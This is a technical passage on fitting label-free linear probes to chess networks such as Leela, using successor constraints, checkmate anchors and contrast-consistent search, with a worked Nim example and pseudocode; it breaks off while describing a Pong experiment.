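A network's policy head and value head can disagree about which move is best. *Beyond Search-Imitation* fine-tuned Leela's BT4 network through self-play, then examined puzzle positions that the original network got wrong and the new one got right. For six of these positions, it shows how the original value head scored the position after each candidate move. The scores are expected points, with a win counted as 100% and a draw as 50%.

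In five of the six positions, the value head scored the winning move 17 to 50 percentage points above the move the policy chose. The clearest case is a queen sacrifice that leads to mate, which the policy ranked third. The value head gave it 100% and the alternatives at most 62%, or +1 against +0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1. In another position, the policy ranked the winning move fifth with a probability of 10%, while the value head scored it at 94%, against 61% for the policy's choice. In the sixth position, both heads failed, and the value head gave the winning knight sacrifice 3%, the lowest score of the candidates.

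The comparison slightly favors the value head, because the policy chose a move from the position before the sacrifice, while the value head scored the position after it, one move closer to the win. When the value head evaluated the same position as the policy, it often missed the win too. Across the positions that fine-tuning repaired, the median of its winning probability minus its losing probability was 0.02, close to an even game. Its scores before and after the sacrifice would therefore violate a constraint that ties a position's value to those of its successors, even though both scores come from a real value head.

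Within a single position, Leela's policy can also pass over a winning move that the network has already computed. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that a smaller Leela network often computed the winning move of a puzzle in its middle layers, but the last layer replaced it with a safer move. Counteracting this preference for safer moves restored most of the suppressed wins. A probe on the middle layers could therefore detect signs that a position is good even when those signs have little effect on the final choice of move.

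### What an intervention would have to show

A probe that predicts results on new positions is useful for forecasting even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. But a probe alone can't show that the network chooses its moves partly by estimating who is winning.

Maia-2 shows that a network's activations can contain readable information that its output does not use. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. The accuracy of their probes varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings, yet in the lowest rating band Maia-2 chose the best move only 14.4% of the time. When they retrained just the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each concept, that figure rose to 82.8%. The activations therefore already contained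 the information needed to choose the better move. This does not show that the low setting works by changing the final layer, because the rating enters the network earlier.

Karvonen tested more directly whether his text predictor uses the information his probe reads, by changing the network's activations. He subtracted the probe's direction for a piece that the network was about to move, to simulate removing the piece from the board. Without this change, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network kept trying to move the missing piece. With the change, 92.0% were legal. The change also made the positions of other pieces less distinct in the activations.

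The equivalent for value would be to add a multiple of the probe's weights *w* to the activations. The expected effect is less obvious, because raising the value of every move by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A change in the network's moves would not be enough evidence, since almost any large disturbance causes that. A more specific prediction is that, in the positions where White can force a draw, making the position look better for White should lower the probability of the drawing move, and making it look worse should raise it. In positions where no move has a known value, the ranking of the moves should change much less. This proposed test assumes that the network compares the draw with its estimate for the rest of the position.

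A test that adds a value direction to the activations would also need controls. Adding a random direction of the same size should have little effect. When Jiao and colleagues amplified random features in Maia-2, best-move accuracy in the lowest band rose only from 14.4% to 16.3%, compared with 42.7% for features related to the concept being tested. Adding the value direction should also leave the readings of probes for other quantities, such as material and player skill, roughly unchanged. Skill is especially important to check because changing it can greatly affect play. In games that started from 20 random moves, Karvonen's network beat Stockfish's weakest level 16.7% of the time, and 43.2% after he added a direction for high skill. A supposed value direction that overlapped with the skill direction could change how well the network plays without changing its estimate of who is winning.

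A negative result from changing the activations would be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes may push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so that the later layers produce nonsense. The network may also keep several copies of the same information, or use it indirectly. For example, Cruz's probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the chosen move.

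## Constraints that link a position to its successors

Without known position values, a fitting procedure can score a probe by how consistent its estimates are with each other, since a position is only as good as the positions its moves lead to. This approach comes from research on language models, where the constraints were rules of logic.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They took yes-no questions, such as whether 22 + 59 is 237, and wrote each one out with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No", so that one version was true and the other false. They recorded the activations for both versions, then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the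 average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Without this step, the direction they found could have separated the two versions just by detecting the last word.

Their probe is linear, with a final step that squeezes its output into a probability between 0 and 1. For a pair of statements $x^+$ and $x^-$, the loss is

$$L = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

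The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement achieves this without distinguishing anything. The confidence term therefore penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. This term isn't enough alone, because a probe that always outputs 0 satisfies it. With both terms, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

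A probe that swaps true and false has the same loss, so Burns and colleagues scored both readings in their evaluations and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

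Neither term transfers directly to chess. A position has no negation, and handing the turn to the other player doesn't reverse the value, because having the move is usually an advantage. The confidence term would push the probe towards +1 or −1 in every position, which is wrong for draws. Dumas and colleagues studied Pong, where pairing is easier because both players have their own view of the same moment. They required the two views' values to add up to zero, and included a term that discourages assigning zero to every view. In chess only one player is to move, so the natural pairs are a position and its successors.

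### Finding a concept by its relations

Kaarel Hänni, a co-author of the Pong study, had earlier proposed a general version of the method in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*. This version turns the relations that a concept must satisfy into a loss, then searches a network's activations for a feature that makes the loss small. Contrast-consistent search is the case where the concept is truth. For a network that predicts how a physical system develops, the concept could be energy, which stays constant over time within one system but differs between systems.

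If an agent plans by considering several options and choosing the best, the value of its present situation should equal the highest value among those options. In one example, Hänni proposed looking for a feature with this property in an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform video game. He and his team had not run this experiment or the other new ones when he published the framework.

He also points out that relations describing how an agent values lotteries don't single out the agent's preferences. For instance, one such relation is that a mixture of two lotteries is worth the corresponding mixture of their values, but the expectation of any random quantity also satisfies this. Some constraints for chess have the same limitation, because a feature other than value may also satisfy them.

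### Four constraints for chess

In the table below, *V*(*s*) is the probe's output for position *s*, $s_m$ is the position after move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the policy network's probability for that move. The mirrored position $\bar s$ is *s* with the colours and the side to move swapped. All values are from the perspective of the side to move, so the sign flips between a position and its successors.

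| Constraint | Relation | Squared loss | Value it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average form | $V(s) = -\sum_m p(m)\,V(s_m)$ | $\left(V(s) + \sum_m p(m)\,V(s_m)\right)^2$ | Both sides play by this policy |
| Best-move form | $V(s) = \max_m\left(-V(s_m)\right)$ | $\left(V(s) - \max_m(-V(s_m))\right)^2$ | Both sides play perfectly |
| Ordering form | $V(s_a) < V(s_b)$ if $p(a) > p(b)$ | $\max\left(0,\; V(s_a) - V(s_b) + \delta\right)^2$ | Any value that ranks moves as the policy does |
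| Colour symmetry | $V(s) = V(\bar s)$ | $\left(V(s) - V(\bar s)\right)^2$ | Either kind of play, if the policy treats both colours alike |

None of the relations includes a reward or a discount, because only the final score counts in chess, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* sets out.

The average form and the best-move form give different values unless the policy is perfect, so a researcher has to decide in advance which value to look for.

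### How well real evaluations satisfy the average and best-move forms

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests the average form on the smaller Leela network, which has a value head. The paper compares the head's direct evaluation of a position with the average of its evaluations after each legal move, weighted by the network's policy. It does this for 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the output did not.

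On a scale from −1 to +1, the direct evaluation of the forgotten puzzles averages −0.15, and the weighted average of the successors is −0.18. For the solved puzzles, the figures are 0.48 and 0.54. The two methods agree fairly closely, considering that nothing in the training loss enforces agreement. The main discrepancy is that the direct evaluation gives a draw 6 to 8 percentage points more probability. These figures are averages over thousands of puzzles, so larger errors in individual positions could cancel out.

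The same value head is far from satisfying the best-move form. In the forgotten puzzles, its average winning probability rises from 21.6% before the solution move to 75.6% after it. Even in the solved puzzles, it rises from 63.0% to 88.6%. Evidently, either the value head's estimate allows for the policy missing the best move, or the value head doesn't detect the win until the move has been played. In either case, a probe fitted with the best-move form could reject a real value estimate in exactly the positions where one good move decides the game.

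Evaluations that include a search come closer to satisfying the best-move form. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela on 400,000 positions, mostly from master games, with a 400-node search. Playing Leela's recommended move should leave the evaluation about the same, apart from the change of sides. It changed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%. In one of these rare failures, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8, after which its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%. With eight times as much search, the number of failures dropped by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

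Fluri and colleagues also checked positions with only one legal move, where the average and best-move forms are the same equation, $V(s) = -V(s')$. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these positions. Forced moves are useful for testing a probe because the equation holds regardless of how well the policy plays. But the player is often in check when a move is forced, so a probe fitted only to these positions might not work on others.

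The best-move form also tends to overestimate values when the probe is inaccurate. If a position has 30 equally good moves and the probe's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 30 estimates will be about 0.2 too high on average. The average form largely avoids this because errors in different directions cancel out. However, the best-move form doesn't use the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't matter if they are poorly calibrated.

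### Using the policy's ranking of moves

The ordering form requires only that moves with a higher probability lead to positions that are worse for the opponent. The margin δ in the loss sets how large the difference in value should be. It makes sense to apply the constraint only to clear preferences, such as a move at 40% over one at 2%, since the order of two moves at 11% and 12% may mean nothing.

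Programmers have long used the same idea to tune evaluation functions. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, trace it to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program Neurogammon, which won a gold medal at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989. The method compares the position after an expert's move with the positions after the alternatives. Whenever an alternative scores higher, it shifts the weights of the evaluation function towards the features of the expert's position:

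$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(\varphi(s_1) - \varphi(s_i)\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the position after the expert's move, φ lists a position's features, and *S* contains the alternatives that scored too high. These scores are for the player who has just moved, whereas the values above are for the player to move.

Tseng and colleagues trained on a million positions from games by strong players. Their program won 86.58% against a version with the same features and hand-tuned weights. The update never uses game results, so strong players' moves evidently contain a lot of information about which positions are good. This wasn't a pure test of the method, because they set the initial piece values by hand and compared positions at the end of a short search.

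A label-free probe would use the network's activations as features and the policy network in place of the expert. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended contrast-consistent search from true and false statements to rankings. Its probes ranked items at least as well as direct prompts to the language models did.

But comparing moves from one position doesn't determine how that position compares with others. A feature that is the same after every legal move, such as the number of moves played so far, never affects the ordering loss, so its weight can take any value. In a probe meant to show who is winning, the ordering form can therefore supplement the average or best-move form but not replace it.

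It also assumes that the policy's ranking agrees with the value in question. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) notes that AlphaZero's training loss doesn't enforce this agreement, even though the network has both outputs. It proposes alternating at random between choosing moves by policy and by value during self-play, which should make the two agree. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head prefers the position after the solution to the position after the policy's choice. The rate is high because the policy got all these puzzles wrong, but in these positions the ordering form would mislead a probe. If the network was trained on human moves, its ranking may also reflect habit, such as a preference for familiar openings.

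### What colour symmetry adds

If White is to move and has an extra rook, the value should be the same as in the mirrored position, where Black is to move and has the extra rook. This follows from the rules and doesn't depend on any assumption about which moves are good. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's values for mirrored positions differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

A constraint of this kind rules out features such as "White has more pieces", which changes sign when the colours are swapped. However, some networks, such as those in *Chessformer*, already receive every board from the mover's side, so a position and its mirrored version produce practically the same input and any probe satisfies the constraint. The constraint would be awkward to apply to Karvonen's text predictor because a game record always starts with White, and often no equally natural record leads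 to the mirrored position.

### A worked example with stones

One version of Nim is small enough to solve by hand. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose a policy plays the winning move with probability 0.9 when there is one. With three stones, both moves lose, and the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. With one stone, there is only one legal move, so the policy plays it with probability 1.

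Let *V*(*n*) be the value for the player to move with *n* stones left, and call the value of the empty pile *c*. The average form gives

$$V(1) = -V(0) = -c$$
$$V(2) = -\left(0.9\,V(0) + 0.1\,V(1)\right) = -0.8c$$
$$V(3) = -\left(0.5\,V(2) + 0.5\,V(1)\right) = 0.9c$$
$$V(4) = -\left(0.9\,V(3) + 0.1\,V(2)\right) = -0.73c$$

Every value is a multiple of *c*, and the equations don't determine *c*. If *c* is 0, all the values are 0 and the constraints hold. This empty solution corresponds to the language-model probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If *c* is +1, the constraints also hold, but winning and losing are reversed, so a player with one stone left appears to be losing.

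The policy's choices can determine the sign of *c*. With two stones, the policy takes both 90% of the time and leaves one 10% of the time. By the ordering form, the empty pile must be worse for the opponent than a pile of one, so *V*(0) < *V*(1). That means *c* < −*c*, so *c* is negative. The choice with four stones leads to the same conclusion. But the preferences don't determine the scale, since −0.01 satisfies these inequalities as well as −1 does.

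The rules of the game supply the scale. A player facing an empty pile has just lost, so *c* is −1. A known value of this kind is an anchor, and it determines the rest:

| Stones left | Average form | Value with *c* = −1 | Value under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *c* | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −*c* | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.8*c* | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9*c* | −0.9 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.73*c* | 0.73 | 1 |

The last two columns differ because the policy sometimes makes mistakes. With two stones, for example, it wins 90% of the time and loses 10%, for a value of 0.8.

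The best-move form needs an anchor too. With *c* = 0, it also gives 0 everywhere. With *c* = +1, the values for one to four stones are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which are correct for a different game, in which whoever takes the last stone loses. This policy rarely leaves one stone when there are two, as a good player of that game would.

### Anchors in chess

In chess, a checkmated position is worth −1 to the player to move, and a stalemate is worth 0. Drawn positions alone can't anchor the value estimates because they are consistent with every position being worth 0, so a training set needs some checkmates.

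A policy network has no move to predict in a checkmated position and has usually never trained on one, so its activations there may mean little. It is safer to put the known value into the equation for the position one move earlier. In the position from Lin and colleagues where White can mate on h7, the average form becomes

$$V(s) = 0.288 - \sum_{m \neq \text{mate}} p(m)\,V(s_m)$$

The 0.288 is the probability of the mating move times its known value of +1, and the probe only has to evaluate the other successors.

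Economists have studied the need for anchors in a related problem, inferring people's preferences from their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates a result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar for a single decision-maker whose choices follow the softmax rule. Choices alone don't determine the level of each state's value, just as move probabilities don't, but they do once the reward for one action in every state is known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model.

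The problem is easier in chess because the rules give the reward for every move. Kang's proof relies on discounting, which chess lacks, but the draw rules ensure that every game eventually ends. Given the values of the final positions, the average form therefore determines the value of each earlier position in turn. Over all of chess, its only solution is the value of each position when both sides play by the policy.

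A real training set contains only a tiny sample of positions, and most are far from the end of the game. Anchors can still work because the probe uses the same few hundred weights everywhere, so the scale it learns near checkmate also applies in the middlegame. But they can lose out to the empty solution. Suppose the activations contain a good value feature with an average squared error of 0.02 on the ordinary constraints, and suppose 1% of the training examples are positions with a known value of +1 or −1, which the feature gets right. Multiplying the feature by *k* changes the total loss to

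$$0.99 \times 0.02\,k^2 + 0.01\,(1 - k)^2$$

which is smallest when *k* is about 0.34. The fitted values would shrink to a third of their proper size, since smaller values also have smaller errors. If the anchors receive half of the total weight instead, *k* rises to 0.98.

### Why one successor isn't enough

To save computation, one might draw a single move from the policy and compare the position with the one successor it leads to. Over many samples, the average value of that successor is correct. The average of the squared loss is not, however:

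$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V(s) + V(s'))^2\right] = \left(V(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(V(s'))$$

The first term on the right is the intended loss. The second is the variance of the successors' values, which penalises a probe for assigning different values to good and bad moves.

With two stones in the Nim example, the correct values satisfy the average form exactly. But the sampled loss is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ in 90% of cases and $(0.8 + 1)^2 = 3.24$ in the other 10%, for an average of 0.36. The empty solution always has a loss of 0, so training would favour it over the correct values. Kang notes that this bias doesn't vanish with more data.

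This problem is well known in reinforcement learning as double sampling. Zhu and Ying (2019) explain in *Borrowing From the Future* that an unbiased estimate requires two independent next states, but an agent acting in the world usually observes only one. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) describes the common shortcut of using the same sample twice, which minimises a biased loss. Other methods train a second estimator to correct for the variance, but this makes the fitting a harder minimax problem, according to *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025).

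The remedy is much simpler in chess. A move always leads to the same position, so the only randomness is in the choice of move, and the network outputs the probability of every move. A program can therefore compute the weighted sum exactly by evaluating the successor of each legal move. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise points out that double sampling is redundant in deterministic systems, because there is no expectation over next states to estimate. With about 30 legal moves, the exact sum takes 31 runs of the network per position.

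If that takes too much computation, two independently drawn moves are enough. The product $(V(s) + V(s'_1))(V(s) + V(s'_2))$ averages to the intended loss but is noisier. With the correct values for two stones, it averages 0. The best-move form can't be sampled this way, because a maximum over moves requires all of them.

### Klassert's proposal

Robert Klassert, who also co-wrote the Pong study, sketched a method for single-player games in notes that accompany the report by Dumas and colleagues. It starts with a nearly optimal policy in a simple grid world, and more complex games such as Breakout would come later. The policy and several noisier versions of it play many games. A separate linear probe for each version then estimates that version's value from the activations, with outputs limited to between −1 and +1.

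Klassert lists four possible terms for the loss:

- **One-step error.** The value of a state should equal the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state. This needs the true rewards.
- **Match to returns.** The value should equal the total reward that followed in the recorded game. This needs labels for every state, so a probe fitted with it is an ordinary labelled probe. Klassert thought it might be more stable than the one-step error.
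- **Variance.** The probe's values should vary between states, which counteracts the empty solution. This needs no labels.
- **Dominance.** The policy's value should be at least as high as that of each noisier version. The loss sets the difference equal to the square of a learned number, which can't be negative. This needs no labels either.

The one-step error compares each state with the single next state in the recorded game, so it has the sampling bias whenever the policy chooses at random. The variance term could offset some of that bias, but it also rewards any feature that varies a lot. In chess, it would tend to push the value estimates of drawn positions away from 0, much as the confidence term does.

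The dominance term is weak without the others. If the probes for all versions give the same output, the differences are zero and the constraint holds, whatever that output is. In a two-player game, the noise would also have to affect only one side, because noise on both sides can raise a player's value as easily as lower it. Even then, noise can help a player whose policy always chooses the wrong move in some position. Klassert's notes describe a plan and report no results.

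A reader objected that using the true reward in the loss feels like "cheating" and suggested that a feature's effect on behaviour might be informative instead, although it would be hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen. Like other probes trained on labels, a probe fitted to true rewards may indeed compute a good prediction that the network itself never makes.

The objection is weaker for anchors than for returns. A return gives the probe a known result for a middlegame position, which the probe should find unaided, whereas an anchor only restates a rule of chess. Hänni treats labelled examples as additional constraints and places label-free and labelled probing on a continuum. On this view, a concept that can be located with a few constraints is more likely to be natural for the network than one that needs thousands of labels.

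But anchors don't remove the objection entirely. Reinforcement learning trains evaluation functions from scratch using the average form and known final results, so a probe could in principle learn to evaluate positions the same way, even from activations that contain only the locations of the pieces. A successful anchored probe would therefore need the same baselines as a labelled one. To avoid results altogether, a researcher could take the sign from the policy's preferences, fix the scale arbitrarily, and use checkmates only afterwards, to test whether the probe gives the mating side a high value.

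## Collecting activations and fitting the probe

The procedure below combines parts of several published studies, but nobody has reported running it as a whole. It fits a linear probe to a frozen policy network using the average form of the successor constraint. The figures are for 10,000 positions and the 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, chosen because its design is well documented. That network has a value head, so it is suitable only for a trial run. The steps are much the same for a network without one.

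### Step 1: Choose the positions

The positions can come from the network's self-play games or from human games. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes on-policy evaluation, which estimates the value for the player who produced the games, from off-policy evaluation, which is harder and estimates it for a different player. If the probe learned from game results, the choice of games would determine whose value it learned. The choice matters less here because the average form describes the network playing both sides, even when the position comes from a human game.

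The choice still affects the fit. A linear probe can't satisfy thousands of constraints exactly, so it will fit best on the kinds of position most common in its training data. Comparing each position only with the next one in the game saves time, but with human games it biases the probe towards the value under human play.

Human games are convenient for comparing networks. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of them so that differences between saved copies of AlphaZero couldn't come from differences in the positions. The network's own games are useful because their results can later be used to test the value under its own play. To match the average form, the program has to draw every move at random from the network's probabilities. If it always played the top move, every game from the starting position would be the same.

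Puzzles are a poor source of positions. In the Lichess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the player to move always has an advantage, so the value hardly varies. It also varies little among opening positions, since most are close to equal. Dumas and colleagues saw something similar in Pong, where their agent's own value estimates stayed mostly even until the ball had passed a player.

The sample also needs positions near the end of finished games, because the probe needs checkmates as anchors. Strong players usually resign before mate, and AlphaZero could resign in 80% of its training games once its expected score fell to 5%, so it is better to have the network play its games out. A checkmate that is never played is still useful, since the program will find it among the legal moves. But the average form weights the checkmate's known value by the move's probability, so a mate to which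 the network assigns 1% contributes almost nothing.

### Step 2: Split the data by game

The program assigns whole games to a training set, a validation set for choosing among probes, and a test set that stays unused until the end. Splitting by position would leak information because positions a move apart are nearly identical. The later position is also a successor of the earlier one, so if the earlier were in the training set and the later in the test set, the probe would already have trained on the test position's activations.

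McGrath and colleagues split by position, but they used fewer than two positions per game on average, so few of the positions can have been neighbours. A smaller collection of games would make the leak worse. AlphaZero's training used at most 30 positions per game on average because consecutive positions are strongly correlated. For a probe, five positions from each of 2,000 games would be a more varied sample than 50 from each of 200.

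Training and test sets can share positions even when they come from different games. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month than their training games, but 14.7% of the test boards also appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening. They kept these boards so that the test set would resemble ordinary play. For a probe, it is safer to remove shared boards from the validation and test sets, or to skip the first ten moves of every game.

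### Step 3: Run the network on every successor

For each position, the program lists the legal moves, plays each one on a copy of the board and runs the network on the result. It assigns checkmates and drawn positions their known values instead. At roughly 30 moves each, 10,000 positions require about 300,000 runs, plus 10,000 for the positions themselves.

The 310,000 runs require little computation by current standards. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, this Leela network has about 95 million weights. If each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for each of the 64 squares, a run takes about 12 billion operations, and all the runs together take about 4 × 10¹⁵. A graphics card that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need six or seven minutes, though preparing the inputs may take longer.

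The inputs are easier to get wrong. Leela takes 112 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Thirteen describe the current position, 13 describe each of the seven preceding positions, and the other eight hold information such as castling rights. When the program plays a move, it has to make the original position the most recent of the seven and drop the oldest. It also has to turn the board round, because Leela always receives it from the mover's side.

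Jenner and colleagues tried replacing the history with zeros, copies of the current position or an invented sequence of moves. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot for unclear reasons. Such a change would look like a probe error in a successor constraint. To avoid these changes, Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without history, and found that it played as well as the original. Cruz used this version too. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* mostly kept the original network and rebuilt the history by downloading and replaying each puzzle's source game. The fine-tuned version is simpler to use, but a probe fitted to it describes a slightly different network.

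A simple test can catch mistakes in this step. The move played in a game leads to the next recorded position, so the activations for that position must be identical whether the program reaches it as a successor or reads it from the game.

For networks that don't use history, only the current position needs updating. Ruoss and colleagues' network for predicting Stockfish's top move reads one line of text describing the board. Such a network can't detect a draw by repetition, but the program can if it keeps the whole game record.

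### Step 4: Choose a layer and combine the squares

The program can save the activations of all 15 layers in the same run, and the researcher can then fit a separate probe to each. Existing results give only rough guidance on which layer will work best. Jenner and colleagues' probe for a later move was most accurate after layer 12. Burns and colleagues sometimes got their best results from the middle layers of a language model. For some models, they also had to choose between the encoder and the decoder, and they used the one with the lower label-free loss. A researcher could choose a layer in a chess network the same way.

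Each of Leela's layers produces 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and there are several ways to turn them into one list for the probe:

| Method | Inputs to the probe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the squares | 768 | Loses which square each number came from |
| Compress each square to 32 numbers, then join the squares | 2,048 | Someone has to choose the compression |
| Join all squares | 49,152 | Overfits easily |

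By the later layers, the network may have stored facts about the whole board in every square's activations, so averaging over the squares could preserve them. The value head in *Chessformer* starts from such an average. Leela's value head uses the compressed form, but it learned its compression from game results. A label-free version could instead keep the 32 combinations of activations that vary most across the training positions.

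Joining the activations of all the squares gives the probe more weights than there are constraints. With 49,152 weights and at most 10,000 training positions, a linear probe without a limit on its output can usually satisfy every constraint and every anchor exactly, whatever the activations represent, so a training error of zero would not be evidence that they encode position value. McGrath and colleagues also joined all the activations of each AlphaZero layer, but they had many more positions, all labelled, and used a sparsity penalty whose strength they chose on a validation set.

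Storage is a problem too. At four bytes per number, one layer's averaged activations for all 310,000 boards take about 1 GB, and the joined activations take 61 GB. It makes sense to start with the average and try the larger versions only if it fails.

### Step 5: Set up the probe

Activations can differ greatly in size, so the program subtracts each one's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes contrast-consistent search as doing this separately for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the statements. Positions and successors should instead share one set of means and standard deviations, calculated from the training games, because the same board can be a position in one constraint and a successor in another, and it must have the same value in both. Separate means would also remove the real difference between the average successor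 and the average position. The average successor is better for the player to move, because most legal moves are worse than the best one. Dumas and colleagues tried to adapt the original normalisation to Pong but never tested it thoroughly.

The probe then computes

$$V(s) = \tanh(w \cdot a(s) + b)$$

where *a*(*s*) is the list of standardised activations. The tanh function keeps the value between −1 and +1, as in Klassert's proposal.

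Without tanh, the average form has a convenient property. The error for a position with no finished games among its successors is

$$V(s) + \sum_m p(m)\,V(s_m) = w \cdot \Big(a(s) + \sum_m p(m)\,a(s_m)\Big) + 2b$$

so the program can add up the activations first and store one list per position instead of 31. For the joined squares, this reduces 61 GB to 2 GB. Fitting the probe becomes ordinary linear regression, in which the anchors supply the only targets other than zero. With a small penalty on large weights, regression has exactly one solution, and no random starting point is involved. Some values may fall outside the range from −1 to +1. This shortcut follows from the algebra and doesn't work for the best-move form, where the best successor depends on the weights.

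With tanh, the program has to adjust the weights step by step, and the programmer must decide whether the gradient flows through the successors' values. Treating those values as fixed targets during each step and adjusting only the position's value is common in reinforcement learning, but it can make the weights diverge even in a simple case. Suppose the probe has a single weight *w* and no tanh, and a forced move leads from a position with activation 1 to one with activation −2. The values are *w* and −2*w*, so the constraint is *w* = 2*w*, which holds only if *w* is 0. But with a fixed target, each step moves *w* towards 2*w*, so it grows without limit. If the gradient flows through both values, the program minimises $(w - 2w)^2 = w^2$, and *w* shrinks to 0.

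Letting the gradient flow through the estimates for both the position and its successors is therefore the safer default. Summing over every move avoids the usual objection, which is the bias from sampling a single successor. The drawback is that a poor estimate for a position can distort a good estimate for its successor, as well as the reverse.

The loss terms also need weights, including one for how much the anchored positions count. Dumas and colleagues changed the weight of the term that discourages zero values, but this didn't help much. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) leaves open how to set a similar parameter without labels, and suggests that a few labelled examples might be enough. In chess, checkmates from the validation games could be those examples because their values come from the rules, but they only test the probe near the end of the game.

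### Step 6: Fit several probes and choose one

Gradient descent starts from random weights, and different starts can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times with a learning rate of 0.01 and kept the probe with the lowest label-free loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeated contrast-consistent search from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. Accuracy barely varied on some datasets, but on one it had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The results were unreliable on datasets that didn't isolate a single feature that differs between the two statements in a pair.

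The chosen run should have a low constraint error on the validation games, but the raw error is misleading because it favours probes close to the empty solution. Schouten and Bloem found this tendency in language models. With the consistency term alone, the fitted directions were ones along which the activations hardly varied, and preventing the weights from shrinking to zero didn't solve the problem. They argue that the error should be small relative to the spread of the probe's outputs. For chess, a suitable measure is

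$$R = \frac{\text{average of } \left(V(s) + \sum_m p(m)\,V(s_m)\right)^2}{\text{variance of } V(s)}$$

Suppose one probe's values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical error of 0.1, and another's have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a typical error of 0.03. The second has the smaller error, but its *R* is 0.36, compared with 0.04 for the first. An *R* of 1 means that the successors predict a position's value no better than a constant would.

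It also helps to compare the best few runs' evaluations of the validation positions, a comparison that *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* proposes for future work. If the runs have similar values of *R* but different evaluations, the constraints have not singled out one feature. But agreement doesn't prove that the feature is value. For contrast-consistent search, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss.

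All these choices have to be final before anyone looks at the game results. With 15 layers, three ways of combining squares and ten random starts, there are 450 probes to choose from. Picking the one that best predicts results would use the results as labels, even though no single probe was trained on them.

### Pseudocode

The following version uses the average form with tanh, for one layer and one way of combining the squares. Here `act` stands for the combined activations of a board with its correct history.

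```
for each game:
    assign the whole game to train, validation or test
    for each of 5 positions s chosen from the game:
        store act(s) and the move probabilities p
        for each legal move m:
            t = position after m, with updated history
            if t is checkmate:   store the known value -1
            else if t is a draw: store the known value 0
            else:                store act(t)

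standardise all activations with the training games' statistics

define V(t) = the known value if there is one,
              otherwise tanh(w · act(t) + b)

for each of 10 random starts:
    repeat until the validation loss stops falling:
        error(s) = V(s) + sum over m of p(m) * V(t_m)
        loss = weighted average of error(s)^2,
               with extra weight on positions that allow mate
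        adjust w and b, with gradients through V(s) and V(t_m)
    R = average of error(s)^2 / variance of V(s), on validation games

keep the probe with the lowest R
```

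## Telling value apart from features that pass the same constraints

A low *R* shows that a probe's outputs fit the successor constraint, but features other than value can fit it too. The one published attempt at label-free value probing had a similar problem. Its probe of a Pong agent's policy network tracked the ball instead of who was winning.

### The Pong experiment

Dumas and colleagues trained agents to play Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent learned first by playing itself, then by playing a random mix of its current and earlier versions. Some agents used one image-processing network for both the policy and the value estimate, while others used a separate network for each. They mostly studied their most capable agent with separate networks and did not examine the agents with a shared network.

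To collect data, they let two agents play each other and recorded every moment from both players' points of view. If *f*(*s*) and *f*(*s′*) are the probe's outputs for the two views, which should add up to zero, the loss is

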